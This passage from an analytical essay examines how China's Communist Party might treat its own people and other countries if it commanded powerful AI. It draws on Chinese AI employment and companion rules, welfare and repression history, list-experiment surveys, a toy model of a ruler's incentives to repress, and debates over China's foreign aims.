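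In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued 18 guidelines on AI and employment. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects. In the full Chinese text, the General Office asks for AI to be used first in dangerous jobs and jobs short of workers, and for caution in industries that employ many people. It also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn workers early and help them find other posts. This is voluntary, and the General Office set aside no money for it.

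The guideline on income distribution is the most relevant to powerful AI, and the most disappointing. It deals mainly with pay scales for AI specialists and skilled workers, and encourages companies to support open-source projects. It includes no new tax on AI profits, no public stake in AI companies and no payments to households.

Chinese economists are openly discussing larger measures. Many refer to the "Engels' pause", the decades in early industrial Britain when output rose but workers' wages hardly did. *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (Zhu, 2026) quotes several of them. Wang Song, who teaches at the party's central school, wants a permanent mechanism for sharing the gains from technology. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thinks this may be a brief quiet period before AI affects employment much more, and wants more universal social protection. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University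 would give displaced workers a stable income, partly to avoid sharp social conflict. Avoiding conflict is a reason based on performance legitimacy, and it would lose force if the party no longer had to fear conflict.

### Protecting users of AI companions

The party has been firmer with companies that sell AI companions. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 bar them from offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The companies must also assess safety, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An analysis in Just Security recommends that the United States learn from the Chinese approach and treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age.

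In regulating AI companions, the party put users' welfare ahead of the money companies could make from lonely people who can't stop talking to a chatbot. It did the same in 2021, when it limited minors to about three hours of online games a week. Both policies suggest that officials care how technology affects people, at least by their own idea of a healthy life. But the companion rules also control what the chatbots may say, and because they apply to companies, they would offer little protection if the state itself used a companion to shape someone's opinions.

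### How the party has shared earlier gains

The campaign against extreme poverty is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because villagers in remote mountains were no threat to the party. Officials registered poor rural households in 2014, and more than three million officials went to work in the villages. They built roads, found people jobs and moved more than nine million people out of places they considered too remote to develop. In February 2021 Xi announced that all 98.99 million poor people in the countryside had escaped poverty.

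The claim depends on a low poverty line. To count as out of poverty, a household needed an income of at least 2,300 yuan per person a year at 2010 prices, which bought about as much as US$2.30 a day, as well as enough food and clothing, schooling, basic medical care and safe housing. The income threshold was somewhat above the World Bank's line for the poorest countries at the time, but China was no longer one of them. Roughly a fifth of its population was still poor around 2020 by the Bank's line for countries at China's income level. In May 2020, the premier, Li Keqiang, said that 600 million people had a monthly income of about 1,000 yuan (US$140). The campaign also counted only the rural poor.

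Xi then turned to the gap between rich and poor. In August 2021 he made common prosperity a central goal, and within weeks Tencent and Alibaba had each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes. In October the legislature authorised trials of a tax on homes, which would have cost wealthy families and many officials money. The following March the finance ministry said conditions were not right to extend the trials that year. As the economy slowed, leaders concentrated on reassuring private companies. The five-year plan of March 2026 still has a section on common prosperity, with chapters on income distribution and social security, but China has no inheritance tax and no national tax on the homes people live in.

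Xi's August 2021 speech also helps answer a question Jackson Wagner left open, whether Xi would drop his objection to welfare once AI had made the country rich. Xi warned against "welfarism" that feeds idle people and said the state should not provide excessive guarantees even when it was more developed and had more money, so he expected to keep the objection in a richer China. But he did not say what counted as excessive, and he was not thinking of an economy in which machines did nearly all the work.

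Incomes remain more unequal in China than in most rich countries. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The national statistics bureau put China's at about 0.47 in 2022. After taxes and benefits, the figure is about 0.39 in the United States and 0.30 in Germany, although the surveys differ in method. By most estimates, China spends around a tenth of its national income on pensions, healthcare and other social protection. The average among the mostly rich members of the OECD is about a fifth.

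*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li and Wang, 2026), a review from Peking University, concludes that AI can widen or narrow inequality, depending on institutions and how companies reorganise work, as well as on which tasks machines take over. One of those institutions, China's pension system, currently favours people who had formal jobs. In 2025 the government raised the minimum basic pension for farmers and others without formal jobs by 20 yuan, to 143 yuan (about US$21) a month. Provinces add to this, but the average was still under 300 yuan, while retired company employees in the cities received more than 3,000 yuan and retired civil servants received even more.

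Policy has moved somewhat the other way. In July 2025 the government announced a payment of 3,600 yuan a year for every child under three, which goes to rich and poor parents alike, whether or not they work. The payment is meant at least partly to raise the number of births, and it shows that the party will hand out cash without conditions when this serves one of its aims.

### Two policies carried out by force

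The one-child policy and zero-COVID both had aims that many people would accept. The leaders who adopted the one-child policy in 1980 wanted income per person to rise, and feared that population growth would cancel out the gains. The average number of children per woman had already fallen from 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1978, mostly because of earlier and somewhat milder campaigns. The party enforced the new limit anyway, with fines, dismissals and surgery. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. As late as 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy.

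Many parents who could have only one child made sure it was a boy. By the mid-2000s, about 120 boys were being born for every 100 girls. The party also had evidence that a gentler policy could work. In 1985 it let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, try a two-child policy with wider spacing between births. The population there grew no faster than elsewhere, but the national policy lasted another thirty years.

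Zero-COVID was meant to keep people alive until vaccines and treatments were ready, and for two years it largely succeeded. By early December 2022, China had reported just over 5,000 COVID deaths, while the United States had reported more than a million. The hardship grew in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant forced officials to lock down cities again and again. Most of Shanghai's 25 million residents spent weeks confined to their homes that spring, and some ran short of food or could not get to a hospital.

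In May 2022 the head of the World Health Organization said that China's zero-COVID policy was not sustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks. The government abandoned the policy seven months later, after the November protests, without preparing properly. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate that about 1.9 million more people than usual died in the two months after the policy ended. Their method is indirect, but the official count of about 80,000 hospital deaths is almost certainly far too low.

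The party took 35 years to correct its mistake on the one-child policy but only about one year to correct its mistake on COVID lockdowns. Lockdowns were harder to sustain because they confined whole cities, including people with money and connections, and drained local government budgets. Family-planning officials dealt with one household at a time, and the policy did the most harm to rural women and to girls aborted because of their sex. The party didn't change course in either case simply because experts told it that people were suffering.

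### What Chinese citizens think

The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government* describes a direct survey by Harvard's Ash Center, which interviewed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 and found that satisfaction had risen. By the end, over 90% were satisfied with the central government. Much of this satisfaction may be genuine, since incomes grew enormously during those years, but people may also hesitate to criticise the party to an interviewer.

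Political scientists can reduce this problem with a list experiment. Suppose they show 1,000 people three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and ask only how many they agree with. They show another 1,000 people the same statements plus a fourth, "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Someone in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal whether they support Xi. The average answer is 1.50 in the first group and 2.17 in the second. People were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The difference of 0.67 must come from the fourth statement, which means that about 67% agree with it.

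Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, using both kinds of question. The direct answers below are from June.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed in the list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

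The list experiments also suggested that nearly 40% of people avoid protests for fear of repression. Ethnic minorities seem to hide their views the most. When asked directly, they expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority did, but in the list experiments they expressed about 20 percentage points less.

Carter, Carter and Schick treat their figures as upper limits on the party's support, because some people may still have feared that the state was watching. But the method can also underestimate support. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on the short list and 2.0 on the long one, so each counts as half a supporter. If real support were 90% and a third of people answered at random, the experiment's estimate would be only 77%. The researchers got similar results when they left out careless respondents, so random answers probably explain little of the gap.

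Hickel reports in *Support for government in China* that other list experiments have found between 62% and 77% support for national leaders or the central government. An earlier list experiment found trust in the national government to be only 4 percentage points lower than when people were asked directly. But some of its harmless statements, such as attending a sports match every week, were easy to check, which made the answers less anonymous.

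In 2020, a majority of Chinese people probably supported the party's leadership, and a large minority probably hid that they didn't. Many elected leaders have less than 65% support, but they face a hostile press and an opposition, while the party decides what most Chinese people hear about it. The surveys also predate the lockdowns of 2022 and the long fall in house prices, and they did not measure whether people would trust the party with AI that made protest impossible.

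### A floor or a share

The party raised the poorest villagers to a modest minimum standard of living, even though they had no means of forcing it to. It gave larger benefits to groups whose work or loyalty it needed, such as civil servants and urban employees. If it distributed the gains from powerful AI the same way, nobody would starve, and the minimum might be comfortable by today's standards, but most people would own nothing of what the machines produced.

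The rural pension would be a good early test, because elderly farmers have very little leverage. Another 1,000 yuan a month for each of the roughly 180 million people on the basic scheme would cost about 1.5% of China's national income, which the country could afford without powerful AI. If AI made China much richer and the pension still rose by 20 yuan at a time, optimists could no longer say that the party was only waiting for the money.

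A legally guaranteed share of AI income would be a stronger sign, but Xi has not yet offered one. The law could set a minimum income at, say, half the average, so that it rose automatically as machines produced more. The government could pay for it partly from shares in AI companies, much as it has already moved about a tenth of its holdings in many state-owned firms into funds that support pensions. The payment would also have to be the same for a retired official in Beijing and a Uyghur farmer in Kashgar, whereas today's pensions are very unequal.

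## Whether a party that could not be overthrown would relax or tighten its rule

The party raises pensions and jails protest organisers partly because it fears revolt. If powerful AI ended that fear, the party's present conduct would be a poor guide to how it would rule. Its leaders might leave people alone because they no longer felt threatened, or control them more closely because nothing stopped them.

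### Why safety might make rulers tolerant

OscarD, the utilitarian who expected powerful AI to prevent another Great Leap Forward, thinks a government needs to rule harshly only if it fears losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, its leaders would have much less to fear from critical speech and some kinds of protest. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, so the police would have less reason to find out in advance what people were thinking. The state might then forbid little besides violent rebellion.

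The argument that a party that could not be overthrown would relax its rule depends on everyone knowing that it could not be overthrown. People who wrongly believe that a revolt could succeed may still start one, and the police would have to stop them. If nobody believed this, the party would not have to treat a crowd with a petition as the possible start of a revolt.

OscarD wrote that authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control, even when firmly entrenched, and that free speech may not add much to people's lives if it can't change anything. OscarD still leaned towards expecting somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today, but was "far from confident".

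The second doubt seems too strong. People who could read any novel, practise their religion and complain about their boss would gain a great deal, even if the government ignored them. But they would keep these freedoms only as long as the ruler allowed them.

The first doubt is more serious, but no past ruler has been as safe as the one OscarD imagines. Stalin doesn't seem to have felt secure even though he had defeated every rival in the Soviet party by 1937. Over the next two years his police shot nearly 700,000 people, and many historians think he feared that hidden enemies would rise up if Germany or Japan invaded.

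### Why a ruler might never feel safe

Repression makes it hard for a ruler to learn whether he is in danger, because frightened people pretend to support him. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist leader of Romania, who stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting the crowd to cheer. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

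Their mathematical model shows that a ruler in a police state learns little from applause. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that he is popular, and that people will certainly cheer if he is. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might get cheers only 10% of the time, so a ruler who hears them can be about 91% sure that they are sincere. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers 90% of the time, the same cheers make him only 53% sure. He then risks either sending the security forces against a threat that doesn't exist or holding them back from a real one. In the harshest regimes he always sends them, because they are ready and using them has little downside for him.

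A ruler could use an AI that read everyone's messages to learn what people really thought. He might relax his rule if he learned that he was popular, but if he was unpopular, he would be able to identify opponents to arrest.

A ruler might be safe from the public but not from his colleagues. Between 1950 and 2012, nonviolent mass protests brought down only about 7% of the autocrats who lost power, while coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down a third. Obedient AI could protect a ruler from soldiers, but he would still have to worry about whoever might take over his AI. Yang thinks an unsettled succession endangers Xi's family as well as his legacy. The more victims a ruler has, the more he has to lose by leaving office, which gives him a reason to keep repressing people.

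### A model of a frightened ruler

A simple calculation shows why safety and cheap repression pull in opposite directions. Suppose that being overthrown would cost a ruler 1,000, in whatever units he uses to value things, and that the chance of it is 10%. He can buy repression in units that cost 10 each, and each unit halves the chance. He wants to keep this total as low as possible:

total cost = 1,000 × chance of overthrow + price per unit × units of repression

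With no repression, the total is 100. One unit of repression lowers it to 50 + 10 = 60, two units to 45 and three to 42.5. A fourth would raise it to 46.25, so he stops at three.

If AI cuts the price of a unit from 10 to 2 by replacing informers and censors with software, his cheapest choice rises to five units. If AI instead leaves the price at 10 but cuts the starting chance of overthrow from 10% to 1%, he chooses none, because the first unit would cost 10 and save him only 5. If AI cuts both the price and the starting chance, he chooses two.

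To find how many units of repression he will choose, we can divide the loss he would expect without any repression by the price of a unit, then count how many times the result can be halved without falling below 1. Today the result is 100 ÷ 10 = 10, which can be halved three times, so he chooses three units. Repression therefore tends to fall if AI reduces the danger by a larger factor than the price, and to rise if it reduces the price by a larger factor. In the example where AI reduced both, the danger fell tenfold and the price fivefold, so he repressed somewhat less than before. If the danger had fallen only by half, to 5%, with the same fall in price, he would have chosen four units, more than he does today.

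AI could also raise what a ruler stands to lose. If he expected to live for centuries and control an enormous economy, he might value his position at 10,000 instead of 1,000. With a 1% chance of overthrow and a price of 2 per unit of repression, he would choose five units. He would be ten times safer than today's ruler but would still repress more, because with so much to lose, even a small risk would be worth removing.

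So far the ruler represses only from fear. Suppose another ruler also enjoys obedience, and each unit of repression gives him pleasure worth 3.

| Situation | Price of a unit | Starting chance of overthrow | Ruler who is only afraid | Ruler who also enjoys obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10% | 3 units | 3 units |
| AI makes repression cheaper | 2 | 10% | 5 units | As much as possible |
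| AI makes overthrow less likely | 10 | 1% | None | None |
| AI does both | 2 | 1% | 2 units | As much as possible |

The two rulers behave the same way today, so an outsider could not tell them apart by counting arrests. As repression gets cheaper, the second ruler starts to buy slightly more of it than the first. Once the price falls below 3, the second ruler gains from every extra unit of repression, even if he is in no danger.

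A ruler's mild dislike of repression would matter just as much. If that dislike subtracted 4 from the value he placed on each unit of repression, he would choose two units today, and none once AI had made him safer and repression cheaper.

The model's numbers are invented, and real repression sometimes provokes the revolt it was meant to prevent. The model also treats safety and repression as separate, although AI might make a ruler safe by letting him watch everyone. He could then stop punishing people for what they say while still recording all of it.

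### Fear or a taste for obedience

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep them in power.

*The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A "tinpot" wants to spend as little as he can on staying in office and enjoy his palaces and Swiss bank accounts, while a totalitarian wants as much power over people as he can get. When growth makes people more loyal, a tinpot can repress them less, but a totalitarian uses their loyalty to repress them more, according to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's later book. If Wintrobe is right, prosperity from AI would make people freer under a tinpot and less free under a totalitarian.

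There is evidence of both motives in China. In September 2021, the broadcasting regulator told television companies to stop showing "sissy men" and other "abnormal aesthetics". An effeminate pop singer seems unlikely to threaten the party, although officials may have worried about producing good soldiers. The restrictions on prayer and beards in Xinjiang also suggest a desire for obedience.

But the party no longer tells most people what to wear or where to work, as it did under Mao, and it did not bring those rules back as it grew stronger. Local governments' spending on digital surveillance also fits the fear explanation. It rises after a large number of protests, especially violent ones, but the protesters' demands make little difference. Officials who cared mainly about correct belief would presumably pay more attention to the demands.

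Fear of being overthrown probably explains more of the party's present conduct than a desire for obedience does. But a party without that fear might still not relax its rule, because in the model even a slight desire for obedience determines its conduct once repression is easy enough.

### What officials did with better surveillance

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2020), a study of about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts, comes closest to testing this. Xu begins by arguing that how a government prevents protest depends on whether it can identify its enemies. Radicals may organise a protest, but they need moderates to join them. A government that can't tell who the radicals are can keep the moderates at home by giving everyone schools, clinics and pensions. Winning people's acquiescence with benefits instead of threats is called co-optation. If the government can identify the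 radicals, it can arrest them instead, which costs less.

China's police ministry built the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, in stages, which let Xu compare places that got it early with places that got it later. The first stage linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip.

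About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005. County governments there then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6% more than those elsewhere. The difference is 3.6% under another method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Beijing paid for most of the system itself, so the cost of the equipment does not fully explain the increase.

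In the second stage, the ministry added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners in a database kept by an American government commission. On average, pilot areas each had about 0.1 more new prisoners a year than they would otherwise have had. The average for all areas was 0.13, and Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, although one of the two estimates fell by half, to about 0.04.

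After the first stage, however, the average pilot county spent about 31 million yuan less per year on welfare than expected from the comparison with other counties, and about 29 million yuan more on security. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Education spending hardly differed. After the second stage, pilot counties had about 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected.

Xu's measures include grain and cotton harvests, which depend on much besides local government, and the security budget, which also pays for catching thieves. The prisoner database surely misses some people. But the two stages used different data and covered different years, and their results for repression agree.

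Beraja and colleagues studied whether police AI prevents protests, whereas Xu studied what officials do with better information. Xu's findings count against the expectation that officials would use it mainly to learn what people need. They matter less for OscarD's argument, because the careers of county officials depended on preventing unrest. Better surveillance made repression easier for these officials without removing their fear of unrest.

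Xu's theory also applies to governments that are short of money, and explicitly excludes those that rely on income from sources such as oil. A party with powerful AI might be rich enough to pay for both clinics and arrests.

By 2017 the pilot counties had no more new political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. In either case, fewer arrests would not mean that officials had become more tolerant.

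Evidence from other countries is mixed. Ritter (2014), in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, studied every state from 1990 to 2004 and found that leaders who were more secure in their jobs were less likely to use repression at all, but repressed more severely when they did. A secure party might therefore leave most people alone and treat the few who resisted very harshly.

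Slantchev and Matush (2019) reach a gloomier conclusion in *The Authoritarian Wager*, using a mathematical model. In their model, rulers who can stop all political activity do so. Weaker rulers may do better to let their opponents organise, because the danger rouses supporters who would otherwise stay at home. Slantchev and Matush think the communist governments of Eastern Europe took this gamble in 1989 and lost. If they are right, some of history's major political liberalisations happened because rulers were too weak to prevent all opposition, and a ruler with obedient AI would not need to take that risk.

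### Mao, Deng and Xi

If repression in China came only from fear, it should have risen and fallen with the threats to the party. The crackdown of 1957 fits this explanation well. Mao had been confident enough in 1956 and early 1957 to invite criticism, but when the critics went further than he expected, the party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists", and many of them lost their jobs or went to labour camps.

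The Cultural Revolution fits less well with the idea that rulers repress only to stay in power. By 1966 few of Mao's colleagues dared to oppose him openly, yet he set students and workers against the party's own officials, and probably more than a million people died. A man who wanted only to stay in office is unlikely to have wrecked the organisation that kept him there. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian denies that Mao fell out with Liu Shaoqi, the head of state he purged, over competing policies. He says colleagues had to guess what Mao was thinking while Mao kept changing his mind and was suspicious of them. Mao seems to have been driven by both a belief in permanent revolution and a fear of the men around him.

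Deng Xiaoping relaxed the party's rule when the party was weak. After Mao's death the country was poor and few people still believed in the revolution. Deng's government cleared most of the people who had been labeled "rightists" and let farmers sell their own crops. In an interview published by the Kellogg Institute, the political scientist Minxin Pei describes a brief period in the 1980s when real political reform seemed possible. But the relaxation had limits. A court sentenced Wei Jingsheng to fifteen years in prison in 1979 after he called for democracy on a wall poster, and Deng backed the army's attack on protesters in 1989.

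Xi took over a far richer party that faced no organised opposition, and he tightened its rule. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng Kai, David Demes and Chih-Jou Jay Chen call growing surveillance and the suppression of civil rights the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between 2012 and 2020. In the summer of 2015, police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. Pei now considers China closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarian rule.

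Repression has therefore not followed the threats that outsiders can see. Xi may have felt more threatened than he looked. Soon after becoming leader, he told officials in a speech, later leaked, that the Soviet party had fallen because nobody was man enough to resist. A strong economy will not reassure a leader who expects his party to collapse as soon as it relaxes control. Obedient AI might reassure him, but he might also decide that relaxing was the Soviet mistake and never risk it.

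### The man at the top

The ruler's character matters a great deal if a small liking or dislike for repression could decide the outcome. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, asked on LessWrong whether Xi was "a sociopath, sadist, or reckless ideologue". Herd thought that if he was not, a Chinese lead in AI might turn out well, because AI would create enough wealth to satisfy almost everyone. The analyses Herd had found described Xi as pragmatic, ruthless and resilient, but neither they nor the replies to Herd settled whether he is cruel.

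In a 2009 American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, a professor who had known Xi as a young man called him "exceptionally ambitious" and a realist, driven by ambition and "self-protection" more than by ideology. This is one acquaintance's opinion, from before Xi had supreme power. If it is accurate, Xi might relax his rule once he no longer needed to protect himself.

Biographers report that Xi had a childhood that could explain a strong wish for protection. He was nine when Mao purged his father, a vice-premier. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards denounced him, and one of his half-sisters died, apparently by suicide. At fifteen he moved to a poor village, where he lived for about seven years. The party rejected his membership applications several times before admitting him.

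Someone with that history might hate persecution, or might hate disorder and conclude that only a strong party can prevent it. Xi's career fits the second better. Torigian, who has written a biography of Xi's father, describes a family that stayed devoted to the party after it had persecuted them. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who has written a book on Xi's ideas, considers him a sincere Marxist. Neither portrays him as a sadist, but a sincere believer is more likely than a cynic to want conformity even after the party is out of danger.

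Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, is more hopeful about dictators in general. In December 2025 he argued on LessWrong that most leaders who aren't psychopaths would use near-absolute power mainly to help people. Scott Alexander had made a similar argument. McCluskey gave Deng and Ronald Reagan as examples of "fairly non-psychopathic" leaders, but said he had little confidence in the current leaders of China and the United States. He concluded that leaders differ much more within each country than between the two.

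A commenter asked how Deng could be a good example after 1989. McCluskey replied that politicians commonly want to keep their party in power, and that Deng allowed more freedom than self-interest could easily explain. The commenter disagreed, arguing that Deng needed economic growth to save the party and that breaking with Mao's policies helped him defeat Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor.

The commenter has the better argument about Deng. Deng gave people the freedom to farm, trade and study abroad, all of which made the country richer, but withheld the freedom to challenge the party. In 1992, when he was 87 and had given up his official posts, he toured the south to rescue the market reforms. He had little to gain personally by then, so he evidently cared about the country's future. But he never had to decide whether to give people a freedom that was no use to the party. With powerful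 AI, most freedoms would be no use to it, because machines would do the farming, trade and research.

### What a successor might do

Repression eased after Stalin died and again after Mao died, which suggests that a change of leader might do more for people's freedom than making the same leader more secure. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors ordered the release of more than a million prisoners.

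The leaders who took over after Stalin and Mao had good reasons to be milder. Stalin's colleagues had lived in fear of him, and Mao had purged Deng twice. They wanted to prevent any new leader from doing the same to them. Obedient AI could remove this restraint, since a new ruler who commanded it would not need his colleagues' consent.

Torigian (2023) argues in *A Hard Act to Follow* that Khrushchev and Deng won power more through prestige, manipulation and force than by offering better policies. The winner of the next power struggle could therefore be a reformer or a hardliner, and outsiders could learn little from his promises beforehand.

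Caplan thinks that China was "amazingly lucky" to get Deng, but that later generations of dictators are usually better than earlier ones. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he explains that stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who come to outnumber the true believers. Xi does not fit this theory well, because he has been harsher than the two leaders before him.

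According to the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua, which cites The Economist, younger leaders, some with Harvard degrees, could make up more than 40% of the Politburo, but this need not change the party's course. Xi's purges give anyone who hopes to succeed him a strong reason to hide liberal opinions, as Deng's generation hid theirs from Mao.

### What would settle the matter

The full test would be to make the party impossible to overthrow and see whether it relaxed or tightened its rule. If that went badly, the result could be permanent, and nobody could undo or repeat the test. People could run weaker tests sooner.

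Censorship of harmless subjects offers the most promising test. If OscarD is right that the party represses out of fear, it should relax first where speech is least likely to lead to a protest, such as novels, religious study at home, jokes about leaders and the history of the 1960s. Researchers could track what censors delete on these subjects in the places with the best police AI and the fewest protests. If deletions fell there and stayed low for several years, fear would be the better explanation for the party's censorship. If censors used the cheaper technology to control taste and private conversation as well, the party would look more like a ruler who enjoys obedience.

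Arrest figures alone would not show whether the party had relaxed its rule, because people who expect punishment keep quiet. Researchers would also need to know what happens to those who do speak. A county where a hundred people criticise the mayor and nobody goes to prison is freer than one where nobody dares to criticise him, although neither has any political prisoners.

Historians could learn more about the party's motives if they could read its own records, as they learned much about Stalin's fears from Soviet archives that opened after 1991. Minutes of the meetings at which Chinese leaders decided to arrest the lawyers in 2015, or to ban effeminate men from television, might show whether the leaders were discussing a threat or what kind of people they wanted the Chinese to be.

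## What the party would want beyond China's borders

More than four-fifths of the world's people live outside China. If the party had a decisive advantage, it might try to rule them, bully them only when they opposed it, or largely leave them alone. Even leaving powerful AI aside, specialists disagree about the party's foreign aims, often drawing opposite conclusions from the same kinds of party documents.

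### What the party tells its own people

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, make the best-known recent case that the party's aims are limited. They used computer-assisted text analysis on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, and tracked three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". Besides Xi's speeches, their main sources were People's Daily, the theory journal Qiushi and speeches by other senior officials.

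Kang and colleagues concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry more about trouble at home than about expanding abroad. It wants secure borders, foreign trade, and control of Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Almost all of these concerns go back at least to the nineteenth century, so they predate both Xi and the party. Kang and colleagues found little talk of leading the world, and they argue that the party does not export its ideology, since it presents "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as a system for China.

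The party could be lying. Kang and colleagues answer that it teaches the same message to children in primary school, so it at least wants its own people to believe it. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter commentary on the article, adds that a government suffers politically if it later contradicts what it has taught 1.4 billion people. This is a fair point about the party today, but it would be weaker if the party had obedient AI.

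Several scholars replied in the same journal. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the texts show what China "says it wants", and that what it wants people to believe may differ from what it believes. In the full exchange, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a count of the words "the United States" will miss.

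A reader of Pekingnology objected more simply that countries that want to dominate others rarely announce it. Imperial Japan described its empire as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. The reader suspected that China's official statements would look much the same whether or not it wanted to dominate. If so, even a perfect count of the party's words could not show whether it does.

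### Doshi's long game

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also studied party texts, but concluded that China has been working to "displace the United States as world leader". In his book *The Long Game* (2021), he divides its strategy into three stages. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, the party's leaders came to see the United States as the main threat to them and quietly tried to weaken its hold over China. After the financial crisis of 2008, they began to build their own power in Asia. Since 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump, they have pursued influence worldwide.

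On this account, the party became bolder each time its leaders judged that American power had declined. Deng had advised China to hide its capabilities and bide its time. In 2009 Hu Jintao, then the party's leader, told Chinese diplomats to "actively accomplish something". Hu's instruction is better evidence than a public slogan because the diplomats had to carry it out.

But China could displace the United States without ruling the world. If it broke up American alliances and took the leading role in international organisations, the United States would lose a great deal, while daily life in Brazil might hardly change. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss takes a position between Doshi's and Kang's. According to Kuo's (2025) summary in *What Does China Want?*, she argues that the party acts abroad mainly to ensure its own survival, by making the world more accommodating to its system.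 If so, the party would care little how Brazilians governed themselves, but a good deal about what they said and did about China.

### Whether aims grow with power

Arjun Panickssery's March 2026 essay *China Derangement Syndrome* applies the limited-aims view to AI. Panickssery thinks Americans who want to win an AI race confuse three fears: that China might overthrow Western governments, that it might grow so rich and admired that other countries would copy its system, and that it might become too strong for anyone to overthrow the party.

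Panickssery finds only the fear of conquest unfounded. China has one military base abroad, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Panickssery also cites Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, who wrote that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, while the Chinese do not claim that their institutions suit anyone else.

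Parts of this account are too generous. Panickssery writes that China has never attacked a country it does not border, but a Ming dynasty fleet captured a king in Sri Lanka in about 1411. Panickssery also writes that China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, but under Mao the party armed and trained communist rebels in Burma, Thailand and elsewhere in South-East Asia.

The essay also raises the main objection to its own argument, which is that peaceful conduct by a weak country may show only that it is weak. In 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army. Three years later it annexed Hawaii, defeated Spain, and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. It then fought Filipinos who wanted independence, in a war that killed some 200,000 civilians, mostly through hunger and disease. Over the next two decades American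 troops occupied Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic.

Peaceful conduct while a rising country is weak is only slight evidence that it is content. Suppose an observer initially thinks the country is equally likely to be content or secretly ambitious. Suppose also that a content country has a 95% chance of staying peaceful while it is weak, and an ambitious one has an 80% chance because it expects to lose if it fights too soon. After decades of peace, the observer should be only about 54% sure that the country is content.

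The American example also shows a limit to the objection. In 1945 the United States had about half the world's industrial output and the only atomic bombs, but it did not try to conquer the world. It gave the Philippines independence in 1946 and let West Germany and Japan govern themselves within a few years. It also kept bases across the globe and helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala. Greater power led the United States to interfere in many more places, but mostly through influence rather than direct rule.

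China's history fits the objection poorly. The party sponsored foreign revolutions when China was poor, and Deng largely ended that support as the country began to grow richer. The party's ambitions changed with its leaders' beliefs at least as much as with its power, so it again matters who would command the AI.

A commenter on Panickssery's essay argued that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no effort or loss, "obviously they would do so". The commenter gave no motive, and people don't do everything that is easy. But if conquest were that easy, a slight desire for deference would be enough to motivate it, just as a slight desire for obedience would be enough to motivate repression at home once that became easy.

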